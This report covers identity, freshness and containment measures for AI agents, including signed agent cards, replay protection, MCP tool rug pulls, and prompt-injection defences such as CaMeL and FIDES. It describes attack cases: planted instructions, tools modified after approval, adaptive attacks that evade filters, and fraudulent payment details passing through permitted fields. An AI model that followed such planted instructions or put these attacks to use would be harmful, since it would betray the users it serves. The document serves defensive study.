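Several technical schemes apply these ideas to agents, though they differ in what they prove and how finished they are. One is the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange tasks. Google introduced it in 2025 and then handed it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent has an agent card, a published description with its name, skills, web address and accepted ways of logging in. Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, the operator can sign the card. Hossain and colleagues observed that agents often rely on descriptions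 anyone can imitate, and signing helps with this weakness.

However, signing is optional, and the operator writes the card. In the terms of Burrows and his colleagues, an operator has jurisdiction over its agent's address but not over how well the agent books hotels. A signed card therefore supports a belief about the address but does not prove the advertised skills.

Web Bot Auth lets websites check which agents are visiting them. A visiting program normally states its name in each request, but any other program can copy that name. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed web address, and the agent signs part of each request, including the name of the site and a time limit. The site can then fetch the key and check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, checks the signatures.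 The underlying method for signing web requests became a standard in 2024. A working group formed in 2025 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing the rest through public drafts. A valid signature identifies the agent's operator, but not the user who sent the agent.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. It relies on existing standards, mainly OAuth, to give agents access. Since a revision in June 2025, the agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. Without this rule, the operator of a harmless-looking calendar tool could collect its users' tokens and try them on those users' email accounts. The protocol does not require every server to use authorization, though, and a token is no evidence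 that the tool's answers are true.

For documents and media, the aim is to preserve provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others support, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to images, video, audio and PDF files. A camera or editing program lists what it did, adds a fingerprint of the file and signs the list. The next program can add its own record that refers to the earlier one. In 2025 the coalition began certifying products that follow the standard.

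An agent could use such a record to check that a photograph of damaged goods came from a particular make of camera, or that nobody had changed an invoice since an accounting program produced it. But most files have no record, and many websites remove records from uploaded files, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery. A valid record identifies the program or organisation that signed it, but the signed statement may still be false.

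### What governments have asked for

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked for advice on how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, how to delegate authority from a person to an agent, how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

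Besides login, the proposed project would track the provenance of users' requests and of the data that agents take in, so that a company could consider both when deciding what an agent may do. Booth and colleagues also asked what could prevent prompt injection and what could limit the damage after it happens, so they do not treat proof of identity as sufficient. But the project would at first cover only agents inside organisations, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use, and would leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

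The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, is more specific. The agencies recommend that developers give every agent its own keys and list it in a trusted registry, and that systems refuse any agent or key not in the registry. Agents should present fresh proof before every privileged action, because an agent may log in once and then work for hours, and a system that checks permissions only at the start will keep accepting requests after the permissions should have ended. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

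The agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identities, partly so that neither side can later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS is poorly suited to that purpose because both ends share the temporary keys that protect the messages, so either could have forged a record of the exchange. The agencies also recommend signing commands, which provides better evidence because only the holder of the private key could have produced the signature.

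In addition to identity checks, the agencies advise developers to use an instruction hierarchy, to have a person approve actions with serious effects, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A company following that advice would not yet let an agent change a supplier's bank details, even if every signature were valid.

In its August post, NIST warned against asking people to approve too much, because users who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. Such an approval is poor evidence that the user authorised anything. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October and set out ten design principles.

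According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions, so that a model misled by a planted instruction cannot extend its own permissions. NIST argues that preventing a confused deputy requires combining delegation, minimal access, separate rules and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

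NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practical guide with example systems. By November its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had released a summary of the comments on the February paper. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* is open to further comments, with no fixed deadline. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.

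Consumers and small businesses are likely to wait longest for secure ways to prove identity. NIST observes that a company dealing with the public has little or no control over the agents its customers use, and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. Similarly, a packaging supplier with three employees can sign its bank details only if someone makes signing easy. Until then, the accounts agent will mostly receive emails that prove, at best, which mail system sent them.

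## The case for attaching dates and expiry rules to information

If the supplier signs an email that gives its bank details, the signature will still pass the check in five years, even if the account has closed by then. A reader can't tell from the wording that the details are out of date either. "Our account number is 4417" reads the same whether the bookkeeper wrote it this morning or in 2021, and it matches the question "Which account do we pay?" equally well in both cases.

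People who favour dates and expiry rules argue that ordinary software should record when someone sent, observed or last confirmed each item, and check its age against a fixed rule before the agent uses it. The model then does not have to guess the item's age from its text. Like a signature check, this check is unaffected by persuasive wording. Network and database engineers relied on such rules long before agents existed.

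### Genuine messages sent twice

In a replay attack, someone copies a genuine message and sends it again. The attacker doesn't need the sender's key, because the original signature is still valid. If an agent signs an order to pay €4,000, a dishonest recipient could send the bank a copy and, if the bank accepted it, collect the money twice.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends putting a unique identifier and a strict expiry time in every signed instruction. It also recommends instructions that are safe to repeat. An instruction to "raise the monthly payment by €500" would raise it again each time it arrived, so "set the monthly payment to €500" is safer.

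The payment protocol x402 uses both an identifier and an expiry time to prevent replay, the reuse of an earlier payment authorization. It lets an agent pay for something on the web, such as a data file, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent's software signs an authorization containing a nonce, which is the identifier, and two times, "validAfter" and "validBefore", between which the payment can go through. The documentation of Avalanche, a blockchain that supports such payments, gives an example with a 300-second window and advises five to ten minutes for most payments. The program that runs the currency records each nonce and rejects any payment that reuses one or falls outside its window.

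These checks stop the money from moving twice, but the seller could still deliver twice. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes a seller whose server uses an outside service to validate each payment. If the server keeps no record of its own, a buyer can send the same proof of payment ten times and get ten deliveries for one payment, because the signature is valid each time.

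The seller can prevent this by recording the identifier of every payment it accepts and refusing any payment that repeats one. To avoid keeping identifiers forever, it can also refuse payments with old timestamps. Suppose it keeps each identifier for ten minutes and accepts timestamps up to five minutes old. A buyer pays at noon. If a copy arrives at 12:03, the seller finds the identifier on its list and refuses the copy. If a copy arrives at 12:11, the identifier is no longer on the list, but the timestamp is too old. The seller must keep each identifier until the payment's timestamp is too old to be accepted. If it kept identifiers for only two minutes, the copy at 12:03 would succeed.

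A window of a few minutes suits an agent that buys something at once, but some tasks take weeks. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025 and now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, is meant to cover these too. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs an "open mandate", which states the conditions for the purchase, and the agent later adds a "closed mandate" for a particular basket of goods.

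AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but it doesn't specify a duration. Other rules limit reuse before the mandate expires. The closed mandate contains a fingerprint of the seller's signed offer, so nobody can attach it to a different basket. The agent also must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the seller rejected the previous attempt. As *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes, agents use these mandates outside any continuing user session, so the user can't end the agent's authority just by logging out.

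### Copies of web pages

Web browsers have a similar problem with saved pages. Downloading a page again on every visit would be slow, but a saved copy may be out of date. A website can therefore send a lifetime with each page. For example, "max-age=3600" allows the browser to reuse its copy for an hour. If the site gives no lifetime, the browser may estimate one, often as a tenth of the time since the page last changed.

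Once the lifetime has passed, the browser can make a conditional request. It sends back the entity tag, a label the site supplied with that version of the page, and asks for the page only if the label has changed. If it hasn't, the site replies with a short "not modified" message and the browser keeps using its copy.

An agent could treat the supplier's price list in the same way. Page text often enters the model's context without the page's lifetime or download time, so the agent may go on using an old price for many steps. The agent's software could keep the page's lifetime and label, and make a conditional request before the agent compares the price with the invoice. The lifetime is only the site's estimate, so a supplier that allows copies to last an hour can still change its prices after ten minutes.

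Conditional requests can protect updates as well as reads. Suppose the agent reads version 7 of a supplier's record and wants to correct the postal address. It can send the correction on condition that the record is still at version 7. If a clerk has edited the record in the meantime, the server rejects the correction and the agent has to read the record again. The server checks the version and makes the change in a single step, so nobody can alter the record in between.

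### The gap between checking and acting

Most of an agent's actions have no such condition attached. The agent checks something, the model spends several seconds deciding what to do, and the agent acts as if nothing had changed. Security specialists know this from older software as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, a program might check that a user was allowed to open a file and then open it by name. If an attacker replaced the file between the two steps, the program would open the wrong one.

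Few researchers have studied the flaw in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on it. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), examined 66 tasks from an existing set of office, banking, travel and messaging jobs, each of which needed at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong checked the correct solutions by hand and found that in 56 tasks, a later step relied on information that an earlier step had read and that could have changed in between.

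Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor, given only the tools' descriptions, detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's plans. Combining two tools into one worked better. With all three remedies, the average gap between the two steps fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

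They also report that the share of executed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. These shares can't be compared with the figure of 56 out of 66 tasks, which counts tasks where the flaw could arise. A drawback of joining tools is that the model no longer reads the first result before the second step begins. The combined tool can make a payment depend on whether the balance is above €5,000, which a program can test, but not on whether the contract looks reasonable.

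The later paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave ten open-source web-browsing agents nine tasks on specially built pages and five on real websites. The pages changed while the agents were deciding what to do. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price was $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked, and all ten agents bought the ticket. Other pages moved a button, put an advertisement over it, or let a one-time password expire.

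Seven agents failed all 14 tasks. The other three avoided the errors caused by moving buttons and advertisements because they chose a button by its identity in the page's code rather than by its position on the screen. That didn't help when the price changed, because the "buy" button was still the right button.

Jiang and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents that had failed everything. Telling the model to watch for changes made no measurable difference. The other defence, a program, recorded changes to the page while the model was processing and cancelled the action if any of them might matter. Over ten runs of each task, the program prevented every wrong action. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds.

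The test counted wrong actions rather than finished tasks, and cancelling an action doesn't finish the task. It doesn't renew an expired password, for example. The program may also interrupt the agent unnecessarily on a page whose advertisements keep changing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as "only if the price is still $500". This condition would serve the same purpose for web pages as the version number does for the supplier's record.

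### Tools that change after approval

A user may approve a tool months before using it. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, lets the provider change the tool in the meantime. *ETDI* (2025) describes a wallpaper tool that a user approves because it seems harmless. The provider later modifies it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the user is not asked to approve the tool again.

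Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool's description changes after a user has approved it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot tie an approval to one exact version of a tool's description. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that the programs connecting agents to tools do not warn users when a tool's definition changes.

An expiry date would be a poor remedy here, because a provider could still make the switch on the second day of a 90-day approval. It would be better to store a fingerprint of the tool's full definition when the user approves it, compare it with the current definition before every use, and ask the user again if the two differ. But *MCP-38* also describes providers who change the program behind the tool without changing its definition, which this check would miss. If the tool runs on the provider's own server, the user's software can't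 detect that change.

### Records with two dates

Stored facts usually go out of date without anyone intending it. Many agents store notes as text and look them up by similarity. The software converts each note and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. If one note gives a supplier's old account number and another gives the new one, both are about equally close to the question, so the model receives both and has to choose between them.

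*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, June 2026) tested whether similarity could reveal that a new note contradicts an old one. On a scale where identical texts score 1, contradictory notes had an average similarity of 0.81, and notes that repeated the same fact in other words averaged 0.80. Contradictory notes can score this high because changing one number in a sentence alters the text less than rephrasing it does.

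Adding one date to each note helps, but it can be unclear whether that date refers to the note or to the event it describes. *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, published by the software company MemoryPlugin, says that a note made yesterday may describe something that happened five years ago. Database designers have long recorded two kinds of date for this reason. Valid time is the period in which a fact was true, and transaction time is the period in which the database treated it as current. Graphiti, an open-source memory system for agents, stores the beginning and end of both periods for every fact.

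Suppose the packaging supplier has used account 2086 since 2019, and a clerk entered that number in October 2025. The supplier moves to account 4417 on 1 September 2026. The company hears of this and confirms it by telephone on 20 September. Its record then looks like this:

| Account | Held from | Held until | Recorded on | Retired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2086 | 1 March 2019 | 1 September 2026 | 12 October 2025 | 20 September 2026 |
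| 4417 | 1 September 2026 | | 20 September 2026 | |

On 10 September the agent paid an invoice into account 2086. The dates under "held" show that this was already the wrong account. The dates under "recorded" and "retired" show that the company didn't yet know, so the agent followed the record correctly. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* (2026) argues that after any accident, people will want to know what the agent believed when it acted. With only one date per fact, the company could not tell whether the notice had arrived late or the agent had ignored its records.

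### Retiring the old fact

The table needs a rule for when a new fact replaces an old one (supersession). MemStrata, the memory system in Yadav's paper, divides a statement into a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is the packaging supplier, the relation is "has bank account" and the object is 2086. When a new statement arrives, the software looks for a current one with the same subject and relation. If it finds none, it stores the new statement. If it finds one with the same object, it treats the new statement as a repeat. If the object differs, it closes the old entry and opens a new one. It keeps the old entry but no longer shows it to the model.

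Yadav tested this on four sets of 20 to 30 cases each, in which a function name, a setting, a software version or a web address changed. The old and new statements differed only in that value, and a model with 7 billion parameters answered the questions. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with plain retrieval, depending on the set. With MemStrata, it did so in 3% of cases in one set and in none in the others.

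When the model could decline to answer, plain retrieval produced outdated answers in 5% to 30% of cases and correct answers in only 20% to 43%, largely because the model often declined. MemStrata produced correct answers in 95% to 100% of cases. Both took about 2.1 seconds to retrieve the notes. Systems that used a language model to sort or check the notes took 16 to 18 seconds and still returned outdated values.

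Yadav makes MemStrata and sells it through a company, and no independent test of it seems to have appeared. The comparison was also hard for plain retrieval because Yadav removed every word that could show which statement was newer, and the model didn't see the order in which the notes had arrived. That isolates the effect of supersession, but a developer could print the date beside each note. Without a comparison against dated notes, the test can't show how much of the improvement requires a fixed rule and how much the model could have achieved by seeing the dates. Training may also help. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) reports that rewarding a model for using the current version of a fact can narrow the gap.

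MemStrata's rule is fixed, but a language model first has to divide each sentence into its three parts. It must describe the subject and relation the same way each time, or the software won't connect the new fact to the old one. This worked for 97% of the function-name changes, where the sentences were simple. When Yadav put the changed facts into ordinary prose, it worked for only 44%, and MemStrata answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for retrieval with a language model to sort the notes. Yadav left this set out of the main results, reasoning that it measured how well the sentences were divided rather than how well the rule worked.

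The accounts department would also have trouble with a supplier that has one account for euros and another for dollars. The relation "has bank account" is too broad to separate them, so entering the dollar account would retire the euro one. The tested version of MemStrata also relies on order of arrival, so if a clerk forwarded an email from 2024 to the agent today, it would treat the contents as the latest news. Its table can store the dates on which facts held, but Yadav leaves using them to future work.

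Fraud is a more serious problem. In all of Yadav's cases about changed facts, the newer statement was true. If a fraudster sent an email under the supplier's name with account 7702, the subject and relation would match and the number would differ, so the rule would retire the genuine account. The agent would then see only the fraudster's number. With plain retrieval, it would have seen both numbers and might have asked someone.

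The company can avoid this by restricting who may retire a fact. An unconfirmed email could create an entry marked "pending", and the old account would remain in force until someone rang the supplier and confirmed the change. The dates would keep the history in order, but the company would rely on the call to decide whether to accept the new account.

### Facts that nobody has replaced

Supersession works only when a newer fact arrives. If the supplier changes banks and forgets to tell its customers, account 2086 stays in the record as current. The company therefore also needs a rule for facts that have grown old.

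One approach is to let a fact's validity decline with age. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula V = exp(−βΔt), where V is the validity, Δt is the fact's age, and β sets the speed of the decline. A new fact has a validity of 1, and its validity halves over every period of ln(2)/β, or about 0.693/β.

For news, Syed and colleagues set β to 0.001. Their paper doesn't state the unit of time, but the example on their software's page at PyPI, a public library of programs, uses days. In days, the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 0.001, or 693, a little under two years. At the same rate, a year-old bank record would have a validity of exp(−0.365), or about 0.69.

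The system takes the lowest validity among the facts the model used as the overall result. If the agent relies on yesterday's price list and the year-old bank record, the result is 0.69. When the result is below a chosen threshold, the system requests fresh information. With a threshold of 0.9, it would do so once the bank record was 105 days old, so for a single type of fact the formula amounts to an expiry date.

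Syed and colleagues tested whether this validity score could separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 897 questions about news articles and got 49% right. The researchers used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The validity score had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.556, which is not much better.

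The researchers report that the score caught 84 of the model's 341 confident but wrong answers. But it flagged about 29% of all answers, and flagging the same number at random would have caught about 100. They say the result was poor because every article in the test had been chosen for its relevance, so the scores varied little.

Another likely reason is that the newest article is often the wrong one. Someone who asks who was finance minister in 2019 needs an article from about that time. In a related test, sorting articles by recency reduced the share of correct answers from 45% to 38%. Sorting them by closeness to the period in the question raised the share to 49% when the researchers supplied the right period. When the software had to work out the period itself, it succeeded for just 38% of questions, and the share of correct answers rose only to 46%.

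Decay improved the ranking of results in two tests on databases of political events, provided that β suited the data, but choosing β is difficult. Syed and colleagues suggest a value of 5 for a patient's vital signs, such as pulse, which gives a half-life of about three hours if age is measured in days. On real hospital records, a value of 0.001 worked best for retrieving vital signs, the same as for news. For diagnoses, the best value was zero, which means that age should not count at all.

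An accounts department could estimate β from its own files. If one supplier in ten changes banks each year, and a change is equally likely at any time, a record has a 90% chance of still being right after a year. That gives a β of about 0.105 per year and a half-life of about six and a half years. The formula is less suitable for a price list that the supplier replaces every January, because the chance that the old list is right drops from almost 100% on New Year's Eve to almost zero a few days later. The company should instead record the date on which the list expires.

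## The case for limiting what unverified information can cause

A fraudster who hijacks a mailbox can send an email that is recent, validly signed and convincing even to a well-trained model. Some security specialists expect false input like this to get past every check eventually, so they would decide in advance what unverified information may influence and have ordinary software enforce that decision. A deceived agent could then do only limited harm.

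In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argued for this view in the centre's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers could stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to prefer instructions, or marking some text as data, adds a distinction that the model itself lacks. David C concludes there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only restrict what this one can do.

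This is David C's judgement about how current models work, and he doesn't offer a proof. His advice would be sensible even if he proved too pessimistic. He tells developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent has, work out the worst result, and constrain the agent with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is still too high, they should not use a language model for the job. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an accounts agent that had opened a stranger's email could do only what the company would let a stranger do, so it could not pay bills.

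### Labels that follow the data

To apply such a rule, the software has to track what the model has read. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) do this with integrity labels, which record how much the source of each piece of data is trusted. The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request is normally T, and an email from outside is U. Anything produced from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them, so combining T with U gives U.

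Nobody can say exactly which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so the software gives the output the least trusted label in that context. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a rule for that tool. Reading a calendar may need no trusted inputs, but a payment may require that both the decision to pay and the payment details be labeled trusted.

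This method, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. It can also limit leaks with a second label that lists who may read each item. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both files may go only to Bob and Carol.

In its basic form, the method is very restrictive. Once the accounts agent opens the supplier's email, its whole context becomes U. The software then refuses every payment for the rest of the task, even if the email is genuine or the payment is to a different supplier.

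### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

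1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the email came from and who may read it.
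3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter stores the address and tags it as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a short program written for the email tool checks the address and its tag. If the user already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can refuse, or ask the user.

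Willison proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model in 2023. It prevents a planted instruction from adding a step, such as forwarding the inbox, because the privileged model chooses the steps and is never given the email. But the instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant would then send the message to the attacker. The CaMeL researchers pointed out this flaw and addressed it by having the privileged model write its plan as code and building the interpreter, which tags each value and makes the final check.

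Willison welcomed CaMeL partly because it doesn't use one model to guard another. He considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. But he worries that somebody has to write and maintain all the rules, and he shares NIST's concern about asking people for too many approvals.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text behind names

An agent cannot easily plan every step in advance when the next step depends on what an email says. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it, such as "body of email 1". The model can pass this name to another tool, or ask a quarantined model to summarise the text, without seeing the text, so its own context stays trusted (T).

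If the model has to read the text to decide what to do, it can send the software a request to reveal the text. The context then becomes untrusted (U), and the software blocks any later action that requires a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the planning model can query the quarantined model about whether an email contains a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. A single "yes" is very unlikely to contain a planted instruction, so a rule could allow the planning model to create a calendar entry even after receiving that answer. The researchers left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

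### The cost in lost tasks

All these systems make agents safer by making them less capable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. When they planted instructions in the material, an unprotected agent built on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks, but none succeeded with FIDES and its rules in force. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

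| Tasks | No protection | Basic agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than the basic agent with labels on every set of tasks except travel, where the rules were looser and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden text. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length, fixed much of that, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But it completed only 56.2% of the banking tasks, compared with 96.2% for o1 without protection.

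The banking tasks are also hard because, in about 44% of them, the right action depends on what the agent reads. For example, the user may ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES stops the agent from following them because an attacker's instructions in the file would have the same label as genuine ones. A more capable model can't solve this without a change to the labels or the rules.

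Estimates of how well agents perform ordinary tasks with CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo from CaMeL's creators. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of agents without it. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's published code completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%, while stopping all 629 attacks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 tasks. The researchers had an interest in a favourable comparison, and their adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so 30% is probably not its best performance. Still, a company could not count on CaMeL completing 67% of tasks.

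*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against attackers who adapt. A language model revised each attack repeatedly, with feedback only on whether earlier versions had worked. One filter designed to detect planted instructions stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. Of five defences that stopped almost all the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against the revised ones. This supports David C's preference for limits over filters, although most of the ten defences tested were either insecure or led the agent to complete considerably fewer tasks.

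Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user didn't specify an action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions the material contained. A clerk who tells the agent to "deal with the supplier's email" therefore takes a greater risk than one who tells it to pay a particular invoice.

### Newer versions

Some of the Microsoft researchers now argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) that these comparisons exaggerate how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness. They note that companies rarely let an unprotected agent act alone. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, for instance, ask a person before taking actions with serious effects. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every action with serious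 effects finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their new system, PRUDENTIA, which tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to T. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but a mistaken endorsement would let all ten proceed. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would stop every harmful action they were asked about, though they acknowledge the risk of careless approval.

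Other researchers have extended CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The model writes a plan with branches for different situations before it receives any information from the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents. Protecting each agent separately substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, and extending the protection across the group generally reduced it further, but by less.

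*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the first step, so that problems aren't discovered when the work is half done. The software searches the plan's possible paths for one that breaks a rule, such as a rule that the agent must confirm an alert before it disconnects a computer. If it finds such a path, it sends a description of the problem to the planning model, which can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

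### Confirmation through a second channel

When the software blocks a payment, a person can still release it. But a clerk who sees only the supplier's email and an "approve" button knows no more than the agent did. The clerk needs a second channel, a way to reach the supplier that the sender of the email doesn't control. This is usually a phone number that the company had on file before the email arrived.

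The clerk should not call a telephone number given in the email or the attached invoice, because a fraudster would supply his own. Replying to the email is also unsafe if an intruder controls the mailbox. Asking the supplier to read out its account number is safer than reading out the new one and asking whether it is right, because a busy person may just say yes. The telephone number on file needs as much protection as the bank details. Otherwise a fraudster could report a new telephone number, wait a month, and report a new account.

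A company can't have a person check everything an agent does. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest three levels of checks for CaMeL. The agent could read open data after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's files on the basis of untrusted data. Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as bank transfers and emails, would need full checks and approval with more than one proof of identity. Few offices would accept full checks for every email, so the level of checking must also depend on the size of the possible loss.

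A company can weigh size and reversibility together by comparing the cost of a call with the expected loss without one. The call is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the information is false, L is the money the company could not recover, and c is the cost of the call. Suppose that one in 500 emails about new bank details is fraudulent and a call costs €15 in staff time. For a single unrecoverable payment of €4,000, the expected loss is €8, which is less than the cost of the call. However, new bank details also affect later payments. If the company pays the supplier €4,000 a month and would notice the fraud only after three payments, L is €12,000 and the expected loss is €24, which is more than the cost of the call.

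The company should therefore require a call to change the record, however small the next invoice is. A wrong note that a clerk can delete in a minute needs no call, because L is close to zero. The company should also limit the total paid to a new account, since a fraudster could split a large sum into payments that each fall below the threshold.

### A false account number in a permitted field

The main objection to these limits is that a fraudster may not need to plant an instruction. Suppose a clerk tells the accounts agent to pay the packaging supplier's invoice into the account named in the supplier's latest email. A fraudster sent that email, which gives account 7702. The agent has to read that number to do its job, and the number looks like any other data.

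FIDES would let this payment through under the rules that Costa and colleagues used in their tests. The planning model receives only the clerk's request, so its decision to pay is labelled T. It uses the quarantined model to extract the account number, then passes the result to the payment tool without reading it. For payments, the test rules checked the label of the decision but not the labels of the account number and the amount, so the money would go to the fraudster even though every part of the system worked as designed. The finding that no attacks succeeded offers little reassurance here, because those attacks relied on planted instructions.

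Restricting the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers would not help either. If the planning model's query is whether the supplier has changed banks, the answer "yes" is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still be false.

Defenders of these systems reply that the company can choose a stricter rule. Costa and colleagues describe one that also checks the details of an action, and acknowledge that untrusted text can otherwise distort those details. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default rejects any action whose details depend on untrusted data. Under such a rule, the number 7702 could not reach the payment tool, no matter how convincing the email was.

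The stricter rule would block ordinary payments too, because the amount comes from an invoice written outside the company. The company would have to take payment details from sources it trusts, such as a purchase order approved by its own staff for the amount and its supplier record for the account number. The agent could still use the invoice to find the right order, and could respond to the email by telling a clerk that someone should call the supplier.

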